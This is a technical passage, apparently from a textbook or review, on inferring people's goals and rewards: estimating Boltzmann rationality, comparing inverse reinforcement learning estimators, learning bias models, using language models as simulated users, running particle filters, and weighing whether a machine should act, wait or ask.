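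Developers therefore have to set the average some other way. By default, Ferrara and colleagues' method keeps the attribute as common as it was in the model before this stage of training, but the developer can specify a target rate instead. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative and suggest that a few judgments from people known to be unbiased could replace it, but developers would then need a way to know that those people are unbiased.

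One of their experiments illustrates the difference. They added signatures to the answers and simulated annotators with known biases towards some groups of names. Standard training raised the share of the favoured names from about half to between 96% and 99%, and the new method removed 81% to 95% of that increase. The starting model used the names about equally, so the experiment's design made keeping its rate the right choice. The estimated biases of individual annotators also correlated at 0.95 or more with the planted ones, but the correlation would be the same if every estimate were wrong by the same amount.

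With 227 real annotators and length as the attribute, the method removed about half of the length that standard training had added. Nobody knows whether half is the right amount, since some of the longer answers may have been better.

### A checklist before collecting data

A designer can carry out most of these checks on paper or in simulation, before recruiting anyone:

1. Write down at least two goals that would make the machine act differently. Include the opposite of the expected goal, and pair each goal with the biases and beliefs that could make it fit.
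2. Calculate the probability of every planned signal under each explanation. If two explanations agree on all of them, change the design, because a larger sample will not help.
3. Check whether the features of the options always vary together. If they do, add options that break the pattern.
4. If the machine will work in more than one environment, observe people in at least two that differ in what their actions lead to.
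5. If the machine will compare people, or weigh a person's reward against a cost, include options with a known value so that β and the size of the rewards can be separated.
6. Include tasks with known goals that resemble the real ones. Record why the person can be expected to have adopted each goal.
7. Measure the real outcomes of people's choices independently, and find out what people thought the outcomes were.
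8. If people may have settled on a favourite, offer some choices without it, so that they reveal how they rank the rest.
9. If several people judge the same material, give them overlapping pairs in which only one option has the suspect attribute. Decide in advance what will fix their average bias.
10. List the assumptions that no planned observation can test, and change each in turn. If the machine's action changes, someone has to defend that assumption on other grounds, or the machine has to ask the person before it acts.

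## Fitting the model to people

Even if the planned data could determine a model, its parameters, such as β, still have to be estimated from data on people. The simplest source is a calibration task, in which the machine already knows the person's goal.

### Measuring β with a known goal

Suppose a researcher asks someone to earn as many points as possible and offers them pairs of options, one always worth 1 point more than the other. The person picks the better option in 80 of 100 trials. Under the Boltzmann rule the odds of picking it are exp(β), so

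β = ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. Its standard error, roughly how far the estimate would vary between repeats of the experiment, is

1 ÷ √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.90 to 1.88. If the person in the hall with two doors took two steps left, door A would have a probability of 0.86 at the bottom of that range and 0.98 at the top. Halving the interval would take four times as many trials.

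The gap between the options affects how much we can learn from each trial. For this person, 100 trials with a gap of 2 points would give a standard error of 0.21, compared with 0.42 for a gap of half a point and 0.40 for a gap of 4. Small and large gaps are less informative because people choose almost at random between nearly equal options and rarely make mistakes when the options are far apart.

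Using more than one gap also tests the Boltzmann rule. Suppose the person presses a button at random on one trial in five and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.95. They still pick the better option 80% of the time when the gap is 1 point. With a gap of 2 points they pick it 88% of the time, whereas the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.39 predicts 94%.

The estimate might not carry over to another task. It is 1.39 per point, so a machine that measures reward in minutes or pounds needs a conversion to use it. People also make more mistakes when a task is hard, unfamiliar or tiring. And the people whose choices produced the estimate may have had other reasons for choosing as they did, like the commuter offered £20.

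### A separate β for each kind of feedback

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether calibrating β helps. Earlier work had mostly left β at 1 or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback, although answering a comparison may be much easier than giving a demonstration. In the simulations, people gave feedback in grid worlds where the colour of each square determined its reward. The machine first fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known reward functions. It then used five new pieces to infer an unknown reward function.

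When the simulated people were very noisy, the machine with a fitted β chose much better than one that assumed β = 1, and almost as well as one given the true value. Assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming too low a one. If someone makes a choice worse by d than the best one available, the probability of that choice under their true goal is at most exp(−β × d). For a choice worse by 1, the limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5, so a machine that assumes a β of 5 may nearly rule out the true goal after one such mistake.

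Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is safe if the person never errs, because the true reward function then fits the choice as well as any other. This isn't quite right, because a reward function that exaggerates the chosen option's lead fits better. That function agrees with the true one about the best option in that choice set, but it may disagree elsewhere. Their simulations are stronger support than this proof for the advice to err on the low side.

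They then simulated people with systematic biases that the machine did not know about. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who attend mainly to the most intense part of an experience. It did not help with people who overestimate or underestimate the chance of good outcomes, because the best-fitting β varied from one reward function to another, so a value learned in calibration was often wrong for the new task. Even a stable β was not always enough to identify the correct reward function. For extremely short-sighted people, β was stable and fitted well, but nearly every reward function also fitted well, so the machine could not identify the correct one.

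The value of β also affects which type of feedback is most informative. In a test of demonstrations, comparisons and stops, demonstrations were the most informative when the person was reliable. When the person was unreliable, comparisons were better, because someone who demonstrates at random will often show something uninformative, while the machine can choose two options that differ in a useful way. Underestimating β can therefore also be harmful if it leads the machine to ask for a less informative type of feedback.

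Seven people took part in the study's user test. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, then fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the machine could choose between the two. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be in general, and all of them were told which reward functions to pursue.

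### Estimating rewards nobody has announced

Usually a researcher has only records of what people did and must fit the reward function to them. The function's adjustable numbers, such as how much a cyclist dislikes hills, are written θ. The likelihood of the records is the product of the probabilities that the Boltzmann rule gives to the recorded actions. For each action a in situation s, the rule uses the value Q(s, a), which counts later rewards as well as the immediate one. Researchers usually fix β at 1, because choices reveal only the product of β and the rewards. Machine-learning researchers often call the rule the softmax, and economists call it the logit. Rawat and Rust show that the main estimators in both fields rely on it. These estimators differ mainly in how they calculate Q.

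Suppose a cyclist comes to a junction. A right turn leads to a road with one hill. A left turn leads to a second junction, where one road is flat and the other has two hills. Each hill has a reward of −θ, and there is no discounting. On trips through the second junction, the cyclist has taken the flat road 70% of the time.

Rust's nested fixed-point method tries different values of θ. For each one, it solves the whole planning problem again and checks how probable the records are. If θ is 0.42, the second junction is worth log(exp(0) + exp(−0.84)) = 0.36 and the right turn is worth −0.42, so the cyclist turns left with probability 0.69. If θ is 1, both values change and the probability is 0.76.

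Two-step estimators, which Hotz and Miller introduced in 1993, avoid the repetition. They use the observed frequency of each action to predict what people will do later. After a left turn the cyclist meets an average of 0.6 hills, because 30% of these trips include two hills and the rest include none. Having a choice at the second junction adds 0.61, calculated from the 70:30 split. The left turn is therefore worth 0.61 − 0.6θ for every θ the program tries. At θ = 0.42 this gives 0.36, as before.

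The shortcut needs good records for every situation. If the researcher had seen only ten trips through the second junction and the cyclist had happened to take each road five times, the estimated value of the left turn would be 0.27. Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by using the fitted model to improve the frequencies, fitting again, and repeating. If the estimate stops changing, it is the same as the nested method's.

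Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for the most random way of behaving that reproduces certain averages in the records. Suppose the cyclist's trips contain 0.73 hills on average. At θ = 0 the model predicts 1.0, so the program raises θ, and at θ = 0.42 the two averages match. A maximum-likelihood program also uses the difference between the recorded and predicted averages to determine which way to adjust θ, so both programs stop at the same answer.

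Some models use the same formula with different Q values. In Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version, Q is calculated as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. The left turn is then worth 0, because a perfect chooser would take the flat road after it. At θ = 0.42, this version predicts a left turn with probability 0.60 instead of 0.69. Researchers who compare fitted rewards across studies therefore need to check which Q each study used.

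The computing costs differ more than the formulas do:

| Estimator | Planning work | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | Solves the full problem for every θ tried | A model of what each action leads to, and few enough situations to list |
| Two-step | Solves a fixed set of equations once, if rewards are weighted sums of known features | Plenty of records in every situation |
| Repeated two-step | A few rounds of the same work | The same, but it corrects some errors in the frequencies |
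| Maximum entropy | Solves the problem and predicts the resulting behaviour at each update | A model of what each action leads to, and few enough situations to list, in its classic form |

With 1,000 situations, one step of the standard solution method takes about a billion operations. A nested search that tries 100 values of θ, with five steps for each, takes about 500 billion. A two-step estimator with ten features needs 11 solutions of similar size, or about 11 billion operations. Neither method is practical with six continuous quantities, since even ten grid points for each would give a million situations.

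For larger problems, researchers approximate Q with neural networks or estimate it directly from recorded transitions. Estimating from transitions avoids modeling the outcomes of each action, but Rawat and Rust point out that it assumes people's beliefs about those outcomes are correct. It would therefore give the wrong answer for the robot operator who had the two levers mixed up.

The most convincing evidence that fitted rewards can describe real people comes from field experiments. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, by Todd and Wolpin in 2006 and by Lee and colleagues in 2026, in which researchers fitted a model to a control group and accurately predicted how a treatment group would change its behaviour. Both studies tested predictions about behaviour and didn't independently measure what people wanted.

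### Google's route preferences

The largest published application is the Google Maps study mentioned earlier, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which fitted rewards on a road network with about 200 million situations. The engineers divided the world into regions, fitted each separately, and used a planning method that needs less computation. This method applies the softmax for a limited number of steps and then assumes that the driver follows the single best route to the destination. A longer softmax stage takes more computation but works better when behaviour is noisy.

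The reported improvement of 16 to 24% is relative. Worldwide, the program's route exactly matched the driver's on 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed rule that adds penalties to the estimated travel time. For two-wheelers, which the engineers could test only in a smaller set of cities, exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some were probably following routes Google had already suggested.

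The form of the reward function mattered more than the choice among probabilistic estimators. In the smaller set of cities, the new program matched 45.5% of car trips with a simple weighted sum of road features and 50.3% with a richer function that included a neural network. With the same richer function, maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods matched 50.1% and 49.9%.

Fitting rewards also has a practical advantage over copying drivers' turns. Google can calculate the reward of every road segment in advance and use an ordinary route search for each request. A program that imitated turns would have to run again at every junction of every route and learn what drivers do for each possible destination.

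### Learning the planner itself

All of these estimators assume that the researcher knows the form of the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A machine with the wrong bias model might infer that the student enjoys working through the night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

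Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the method needs some assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They then add one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm:

1. The machine knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It trains a neural network to turn those rewards and environments into the person's behaviour. It then freezes the network and adjusts the unknown rewards in other tasks until the network's output matches what the person did there.
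2. The person is close to optimal. The machine trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, uses it to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

The researchers tested both algorithms on 12 kinds of simulated people in small mazes. Six were noiseless: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one who overestimated how reliably their moves would work, and one who underestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these. The algorithms received 8,000 complete policies, and the first also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The researchers scored each method by planning with its inferred rewards and measuring how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They also measured how often each method correctly predicted a person's moves after the walls changed.

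| Method | True reward earned, average of all 12 | True reward earned, optimal person | Moves predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Start from optimal, then adjust both | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from nothing | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
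| Exact planning program, assumed optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The first five rows allow a fair comparison because they all use a neural network as the planner. In those rows, learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. Known rewards helped most with people who were both biased and noisy. For noisy naive discounters, the first algorithm earned 98.5% and the second 75.8%.

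The last row replaces the network with an exact planning program. The program earned 98.1% with an optimal person, over 11 points more than the first algorithm, and it also did better with the noiseless biased people. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results suggest a narrower conclusion, because the exact program earned only 8.7% with a noisy but unbiased person, apparently because it assigned mistakes almost no probability. The study did not include an exact planner with a fitted β, which would have been a more useful comparison.

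The last column shows the risk of choosing a model by how well it predicts. The network that learned both the planner and the rewards from scratch predicted moves best but recovered almost none of the reward. It had found a combination of the two that reproduced the behaviour, but its rewards were useless with any other planner. The exact program had the opposite result, partly because many situations had several equally good moves and it often predicted the wrong one.

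Real people will not supply thousands of complete policies with known rewards, so later work has tended to start with a planning program and add what can be learned from a small amount of human data.

### Eight human models in a building game

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of fitting the model to people, using a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, so the assistant has to infer the house from what the person does. To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of the person that could play a very large number of games.

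They collected 18 games from five people. In half of these, an experienced player acted as the assistant. Because the researchers had assigned the blueprints, these games were a calibration task. They then built three types of model:

- Two reward-based models, trained with the standard reinforcement-learning programs PPO and AlphaZero, tried to finish the house as efficiently as possible. The PPO model was an approximation of the Boltzmann rule.
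- Three imitation models learned to predict people's next actions. One learned from games people played alone, one from games with the assistant, and one from both.
- Three combined models, made with a method called piKL, used an imitation model to suggest likely actions and then searched ahead for those that would also make progress on the house.

The prediction scores below measure how improbable people's real actions were under each model, on average, so lower is better. The last two columns show how much of the house each model completed when building alone.

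| Human model | Surprise, people alone | Surprise, people with an assistant | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, with assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| Combined, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
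| Combined, with assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| Combined, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted their actions very badly. If the scores use natural logarithms, the best imitation model gave people's actions a typical probability of 15%, and the PPO model gave them about 5 in a million. 15% is high for a game with over 20,000 possible actions. But the imitation models built more slowly than people. A small error puts such a model in a situation the human players rarely encountered, where it makes more errors. The combined models predicted people's actions slightly less well than the imitation models but built at nearly the same rate as people.

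To find out which human model produces the best assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight and tested it with the others. Assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, measured by how much of the house got built and how few actions the simulated person needed. The most predictive model was therefore not the most useful for training, although it predicted only slightly better. All the test partners were simulated, and some were combined models themselves, which may have favoured assistants trained with similar ones.

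The researchers chose the assistant trained with the combined model that used all the data, and tested it with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it in random order alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate the expert helper, and with the expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the chosen assistant than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the chosen assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and the expert 4.0. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, the chosen assistant would remove others like them. The study shows that a combined model is good enough to train a useful assistant, but not that it is the best model for real users, because assistants trained with other human models were not tested on real people.

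### Language models in place of people

Human-like behaviour is much easier to get from large language models. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train a chat assistant by prompting a language model to play a user with a given task, perhaps after training it further on real conversations. The language model would then serve as the forward model of the person, rather than inferring the person's goal directly.

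The evidence so far suggests caution. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 language models on 20 datasets of human answers, covering moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality questionnaires and other tasks. The models had to predict how a group of people would divide between the options. The score is

100 × (1 − distance from the real answers ÷ distance of an even split from the real answers)

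where the distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of proportions. If 70% of people would divert a train, an even split is off by 0.2. A model that predicts 58% or 82% is off by 0.12 and scores 40. A model that predicts 95% scores −25, although it has correctly identified the more popular answer. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by an average over each dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.)

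The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting an even split. Larger models did better, but reasoning longer before answering did not help. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people largely agreed and made them worse where people were divided. Models were also worse at predicting particular groups, especially religious and ideological ones. Much more capable models have appeared since, and the trend with size suggests that they would score higher. But greater capability alone may not fix the poor predictions where people are divided.

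Other researchers report similar problems. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that language models may predict the direction of an effect but not its strength, and can be more accurate than people. It adds that most of the studies looked at people in general, not at individuals. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) cites research in which models prompted with only an identity group described the group as outsiders do and understated the differences among its members.

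When inferring goals, it is particularly harmful to model a person as more accurate than they are. Suppose a language model takes the calibration test in place of the person and picks the better option 97 times out of 100. The estimate of β is then 3.48 instead of 1.39. If the real person wants to go to door A but takes one careless step to the right, the machine will give door B a probability of 0.97, when the correct figure is 0.80. Overestimating β in this way did the most damage in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations.

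SimBench measures how well models predict a group's answers, whereas a forward model has to predict one person's signals given that person's goal. A developer who wants to use a language model as a forward model could give it and some real people the same tasks with known goals, then compare how often the model and the people make each kind of mistake. A few dozen people might be enough to correct an inflated β, but not to show that the model represents rarer habits correctly.

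### Recovering known answers from simulated people

Before collecting this data, a researcher can check whether the fitting procedure works by running a parameter-recovery test. They choose parameter values, simulate as many signals from the model as they plan to collect, fit the model to the simulated signals, and compare the estimates with the values they chose. They repeat this many times, with values across the range they expect in real people.

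For the person with a β of 1.39, estimates in the test would typically be off by 0.25 after 100 trials and by about 0.56 after 20. After ten trials, 11% of simulated people would have made no mistakes, so their estimated β would be infinite. A prior on β would prevent that, but their estimates would then depend mostly on the prior.

The test should compare every quantity that the machine will use, above all the rewards. Shah and colleagues ran such a test, and the network that learned everything from scratch would have passed if they had looked only at its predictions. Recovery is also easiest when the model itself generated the data, so the researcher should repeat the test on simulated people with biases that the model leaves out, as Ghosal and colleagues did.

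Recovery tests are most useful for deciding whether the planned data can support an extra parameter. Suppose the researcher wants to allow for people sometimes pressing a button at random, as in the example with a β of 1.95. With 100 trials at a gap of 1 point and 100 at a gap of 2, the standard error of β would be about 0.75, because a few more random presses and a slightly lower β affect the data in nearly the same way. Widening the larger gap to 4 points would reduce the standard error to about 0.53 with the same number of trials, because almost every mistake at that gap is a random press.

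## Inferring the goal at run time and choosing the next question

A machine that works alongside someone has only seconds to update its posterior after each signal. The forward model takes up most of that time because it must predict what the person would do under each candidate goal, while applying Bayes' rule is almost instant. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* that a Boltzmann model of a partner may require solving a separate decision problem for each goal. If one such problem takes 0.2 seconds, four goals take under a second and 1,000 take over three minutes. AssistanceZero's building game has far too many possible houses for this approach.

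### Listing every goal

The simplest solution is to plan in advance. Before the person arrives, the machine solves the planning problem for each goal on a list and stores the probability of every action in every situation. When the person acts, the machine looks up the probability of that action under each goal and applies Bayes' rule. Even with 1,000 goals, this update takes well under a second.

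The method works if there are few enough goals and situations to store, but much of the planning is for situations that never arise. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, find it implausible that people plan this way, since people quickly judge others' goals in places they have never seen. Their program plans only for the positions it needs. It runs A*, a standard route-finding method, backwards from each goal, so it can reuse most of the work for one position when it considers the next.

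Even with a short list of goals, inference can be hard to compute if there are many ways to pursue each one. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person cook one of 30 meals. If ten steps of a recipe can come in any order, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, and the probability of an action under that recipe is an average over all of them. In such cases a machine can use a sample of the possibilities or a neural network trained on them.

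### Following a sample of guesses

A particle filter keeps a limited number of guesses, called particles, and updates them as the person acts. In 2020 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used one in which each particle consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. The filter works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a set of goals from the prior, and plan a few steps ahead for each.
2. When the person acts, weight each particle by the probability that its plan gives to the action.
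3. Take each goal's share of the total weight as its posterior probability.
4. Copy the particles with large weights and drop those with small ones.
5. Extend any plan that has run out, and wait for the next action.

In the example of the person in the hall with two doors, suppose inference starts with 50 particles for each door. After a left step, each particle for door A has a weight of 0.73 and each one for door B has a weight of 0.27, so door A has a probability of 0.73, as in the exact calculation. Copying and dropping particles then leaves about 73 for A and 27 for B.

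Partial plans save time because the machine never plans a whole route for a goal that the next few actions will rule out. They also make the model more realistic. A simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead may pick up a key that turns out to be useless, so the filter can infer a person's goal even when their plan is failing.

The main danger is that the filter loses the correct goal. After five left steps, the exact probability of door B is 0.7%, and a filter with 100 particles will often have no particles left for that door. If the person then turns round, the filter can't recover door B, however many right steps follow, unless it also adds new guesses. With 1,000 possible goals and 100 particles, most goals have no particle even at the start.

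### Sampling what came before

Sometimes the machine sees only where the person is now, not what they did earlier. Chandra and colleagues give the example of someone standing next to a green key in a maze. An observer infers that they want the blue gem, because the gem is behind a door that the green key opens.

As with the state of a room, the likelihood is a sum over possible pasts, but here each path also continues to the goal:

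P(position | goal) = the sum of P(path | goal) ÷ length of path, over all paths through that position

Dividing by the length reflects the assumption that someone could have taken the snapshot at any moment on the path. A person is more likely to be at a particular spot if their whole walk has five steps than if it has fifty.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues had estimated this sum by simulating complete walks from possible starting points and keeping those that passed through the observed position. Most walks missed it, so they needed over 300,000 walks per goal in a grid of only 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues start from the observed position instead:

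1. Simulate the person forwards from that position to the goal.
2. Step backwards from the same position, favouring earlier positions from which the person would probably have moved to the later one.
3. After each backward step, stop with a fixed probability, such as one in five.
4. Weight the result to correct for the favoured steps and for the random stopping.

If the stopping probability is one in five, the program multiplies a path's weight by 1.25 each time it continues the path and by 5 when it stops. On average, this gives long and short pasts the correct relative weight. Programs that draw three-dimensional scenes use the same techniques to trace light rays backwards from the camera, because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera.

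Every sample now passes through the observed position, and ten samples per goal gave inferences of comparable quality. If a simulated walk takes a millisecond, 300,000 walks take five minutes and ten take a hundredth of a second. The actual speedup is smaller, because each backward step needs extra calculation, but still very large.

Ten samples leave some noise in the posterior. Suppose a snapshot is equally likely under two goals, but the estimate for one is 30% too high and the estimate for the other is 30% too low. The machine will give the first goal a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.5. Chandra and colleagues report that their results correlate well with people's judgments in three behavioural studies, but these studies, like Baker and colleagues' experiments, measure only agreement with onlookers.

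### Training a network in advance

A developer can also do most of the computation during training. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, train a network to infer a reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. The network takes a situation and an action and outputs a bell curve over the reward, with a mean and a spread. A companion network estimates the value of each action, counting later rewards, so the program doesn't have to solve a new planning problem for every reward function it considers. Training maximises

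average of log P(feedback | reward) − distance of the network's probabilities from the prior

The average is over rewards drawn from the network's bell curves. The first term favors explanations that fit the feedback, and the second discourages certainty that the feedback doesn't justify.

Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood. For stops, Baur and colleagues model when the person presses the button, and not only whether they do:

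P(stop now, if not stopped before) = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated loss)

The accumulated loss is how much worse the robot's actions have been than the best available ones, though older mistakes may count for less. λ measures how unforgiving the person is. If λ is 0.5 and the robot loses 1 at every step, the probability of a stop is 0.39 at the first step, 0.63 at the second and 0.78 at the third. But if every action so far has been the best one under some goal, the formula gives a stop probability of zero under that goal. If the formula is taken literally, one accidental press would rule that goal out, which is the problem the Boltzmann rule was meant to avoid.

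Baur and colleagues report that combining several kinds of feedback recovers rewards better than using a single kind, and produces policies that work better when the environment changes. However, because the network uses a separate bell curve for each action, it cannot represent the belief that the person wants either door A or door B but not both. The weight developers give the second term in training also affects how certain the network appears.

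MAVRL is also not quite a run-time method, because its network learns from one fixed collection of feedback. If the person presses stop again, the estimate doesn't change until the network has trained on the new press.

A network that takes the person's actions as input can respond immediately. For the cooking task, Ghose and colleagues generated 10,000 valid action sequences for each of the 30 meals and trained a network to name the meal from the actions. It named the right meal for 84% of the held-out test sequences. With enough training examples, such a network approximates the posterior, because outputting the correct probabilities minimises its training error. The forward model here is the program that generated the sequences, so the probabilities may be wrong for real cooks who work in an order the program never produces.

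### Language models that predict the person

Several 2026 systems use models that already know a good deal about how people behave. Mangalindan and colleagues built one for a game in which a person and a robot arm assemble coloured pieces into a three-dimensional structure. They sit on opposite sides, and each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from there. The robot infers the person's picture as follows:

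1. For each candidate picture, a language model predicts what the person would do if that were their target.
2. The language model compares these predictions with the person's actual moves and scores how well they match.
3. The program uses the scores in place of the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

This keeps the structure of inverse planning but avoids computing the best policy for each goal. Its weak point is the scores, because the posterior depends on their relative sizes as well as their order. Suppose four pictures have equal prior probabilities and scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The first picture then has a posterior of 0.5. If another language model gave the squares of those scores, 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, the ranking would be the same but the first picture's posterior would be 0.73. Squaring the scores has the same effect as doubling β.

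Five graduate students played the game with the robot. They needed an average of 5.2 steps when the robot inferred their picture and 6.4 when it used the same language model without that inference. Average trust scores were 84.9 with the inference and 81.1 without it. With five people, these differences could easily be due to chance. The average probability of the correct picture rose after each of the two updates in a game, but that doesn't show whether the probabilities were accurate. Mangalindan and colleagues leave calibrated uncertainty to future work.

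They also tested a robot trained by reinforcement learning with a simulated partner that learned alongside it. Four of the five students gave up on it in frustration. In simulation, two programs trained this way finished the task in five steps every time, but when one was paired with a language model, the pair never finished within the 15-step limit. Training with a partner that behaves so differently from people had not prepared the program for other partners.

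*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) infers goals from video. One video-language model watches a scene and proposes possible goals in ordinary words, such as "make coffee". A second model scores the five best proposals and picks the one with the highest score. The designers say forward-inverse modelling inspired the system, but neither stage predicts what a person with a given goal would do. The system infers goals directly from behaviour, so it has no forward model to check separately.

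The advantage is that nobody has to list the goals in advance. But if the right goal is missing from the five proposals, the system can only choose a wrong one. Rahimi and colleagues report up to 80% accuracy, which matched human performance. Accuracy measures how often the top choice is right, so a system can score well even if its probabilities are badly inflated.

A system's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the goals it assigns a probability of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. A developer can test this by running the system on calibration tasks, grouping its outputs by probability, and counting how often each group was right. Neither system's scores should count as calibrated probabilities without such a test. Calibration matters a great deal when the machine has to decide whether it knows enough to act, though it may not matter much if the machine only has to pick the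 most likely goal.

### Acting, waiting or asking

Suppose a machine gives goal A a probability of 0.7 and goal B a probability of 0.3. Acting for the right goal is worth 1, acting for the wrong one costs 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting for A now is therefore worth

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1

The machine could instead ask the person, at a cost of 0.2 for the interruption. Suppose the answer is right 90% of the time, whichever goal the person has. There are two cases:

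- The person says A, with probability 0.66. The posterior for A rises to 0.95, and acting for A is worth 0.86.
- The person says B, with probability 0.34. The posterior for B is 0.79, and acting for B is worth 0.38.

The average is 0.66 × 0.86 + 0.34 × 0.38, or about 0.7. After subtracting the cost, asking is worth 0.5.

Waiting can also help, because the person may reveal the goal without being interrupted. Suppose that, as in the hall with two doors, the next step has probability 0.73 under the goal it fits and 0.27 under the other, and that waiting lowers the payoff by 0.1. If the step fits A, the posterior for A rises to 0.86 and acting is worth 0.59. If it fits B, the two goals are almost equally likely and the machine's best choice is to do nothing.

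| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Act for A now | 0.10 |
| Watch one more step, then decide | 0.25 |
| Ask, then decide | 0.50 |

The ranking depends on how accurate the answers are and how probable A already is. If answers were right only 70% of the time, asking would be worth 0.11, barely more than acting immediately. With answers that are right 90% of the time, the machine should ask until the probability of A reaches about 0.84, and above that it should act.

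An overconfident machine will therefore stop asking too soon. When it assigns a goal a probability of 0.9, it calculates that acting is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 0.59, so it acts. If such goals are correct only 70% of the time, acting is really worth 0.1, and asking would have been worth 0.5.

### Questions about what the teaching missed

Most studies of active learning choose questions by information gain instead of by value. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, measured in bits. In the example above, the answer reduces the posterior's entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.43 on average, a gain of 0.46 (computed before rounding). This measure is convenient because it doesn't require estimating how bad each mistake would be. But it gives all uncertainty equal weight. If the machine would do the same thing under both goals, the answer would still provide 0.46 bits, but asking would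 only lose 0.2 in value.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses information gain but first adjusts the robot's beliefs so that it asks about the right things. In the paper's example, a robot has learned from demonstrations how to carry a coffee cup. People can attend to only so much at once, so someone giving a demonstration may keep the cup well away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to their own body. A standard method would treat this as evidence that they don't mind having hot coffee nearby, and would use its first few questions to correct that mistake.

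Their robot sorts the features of the task into three groups, using an existing method together with a language model. It then changes the posterior from the demonstrations before using it as the prior for questions:

| Feature | What the robot believes before asking |
|---|---|
| Well taught, such as distance from the laptop | Keeps what it learned from the demonstrations |
| Poorly taught, such as distance from the person | Forgets what it learned and becomes fully uncertain |
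| Irrelevant, such as distance from an apple | Assumes it hardly matters |

The robot is now most uncertain about the poorly taught features, so the question with the greatest information gain will usually show two paths that differ in those features.

In simulation, this robot's rewards scored 13% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11% higher after ten. When it mistook a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one, it lost useful information and needed several answers to recover.

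The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In the forward model, β then has a separate value for each feature, set to zero for any the robot did not mention. Twelve people tested both ideas, with ten questions for each of two tasks. The adjusted prior and the explanations each improved the inferred rewards significantly, and using both helped more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told participants what to want and gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study does not test whether the robot could find these features itself with real people.

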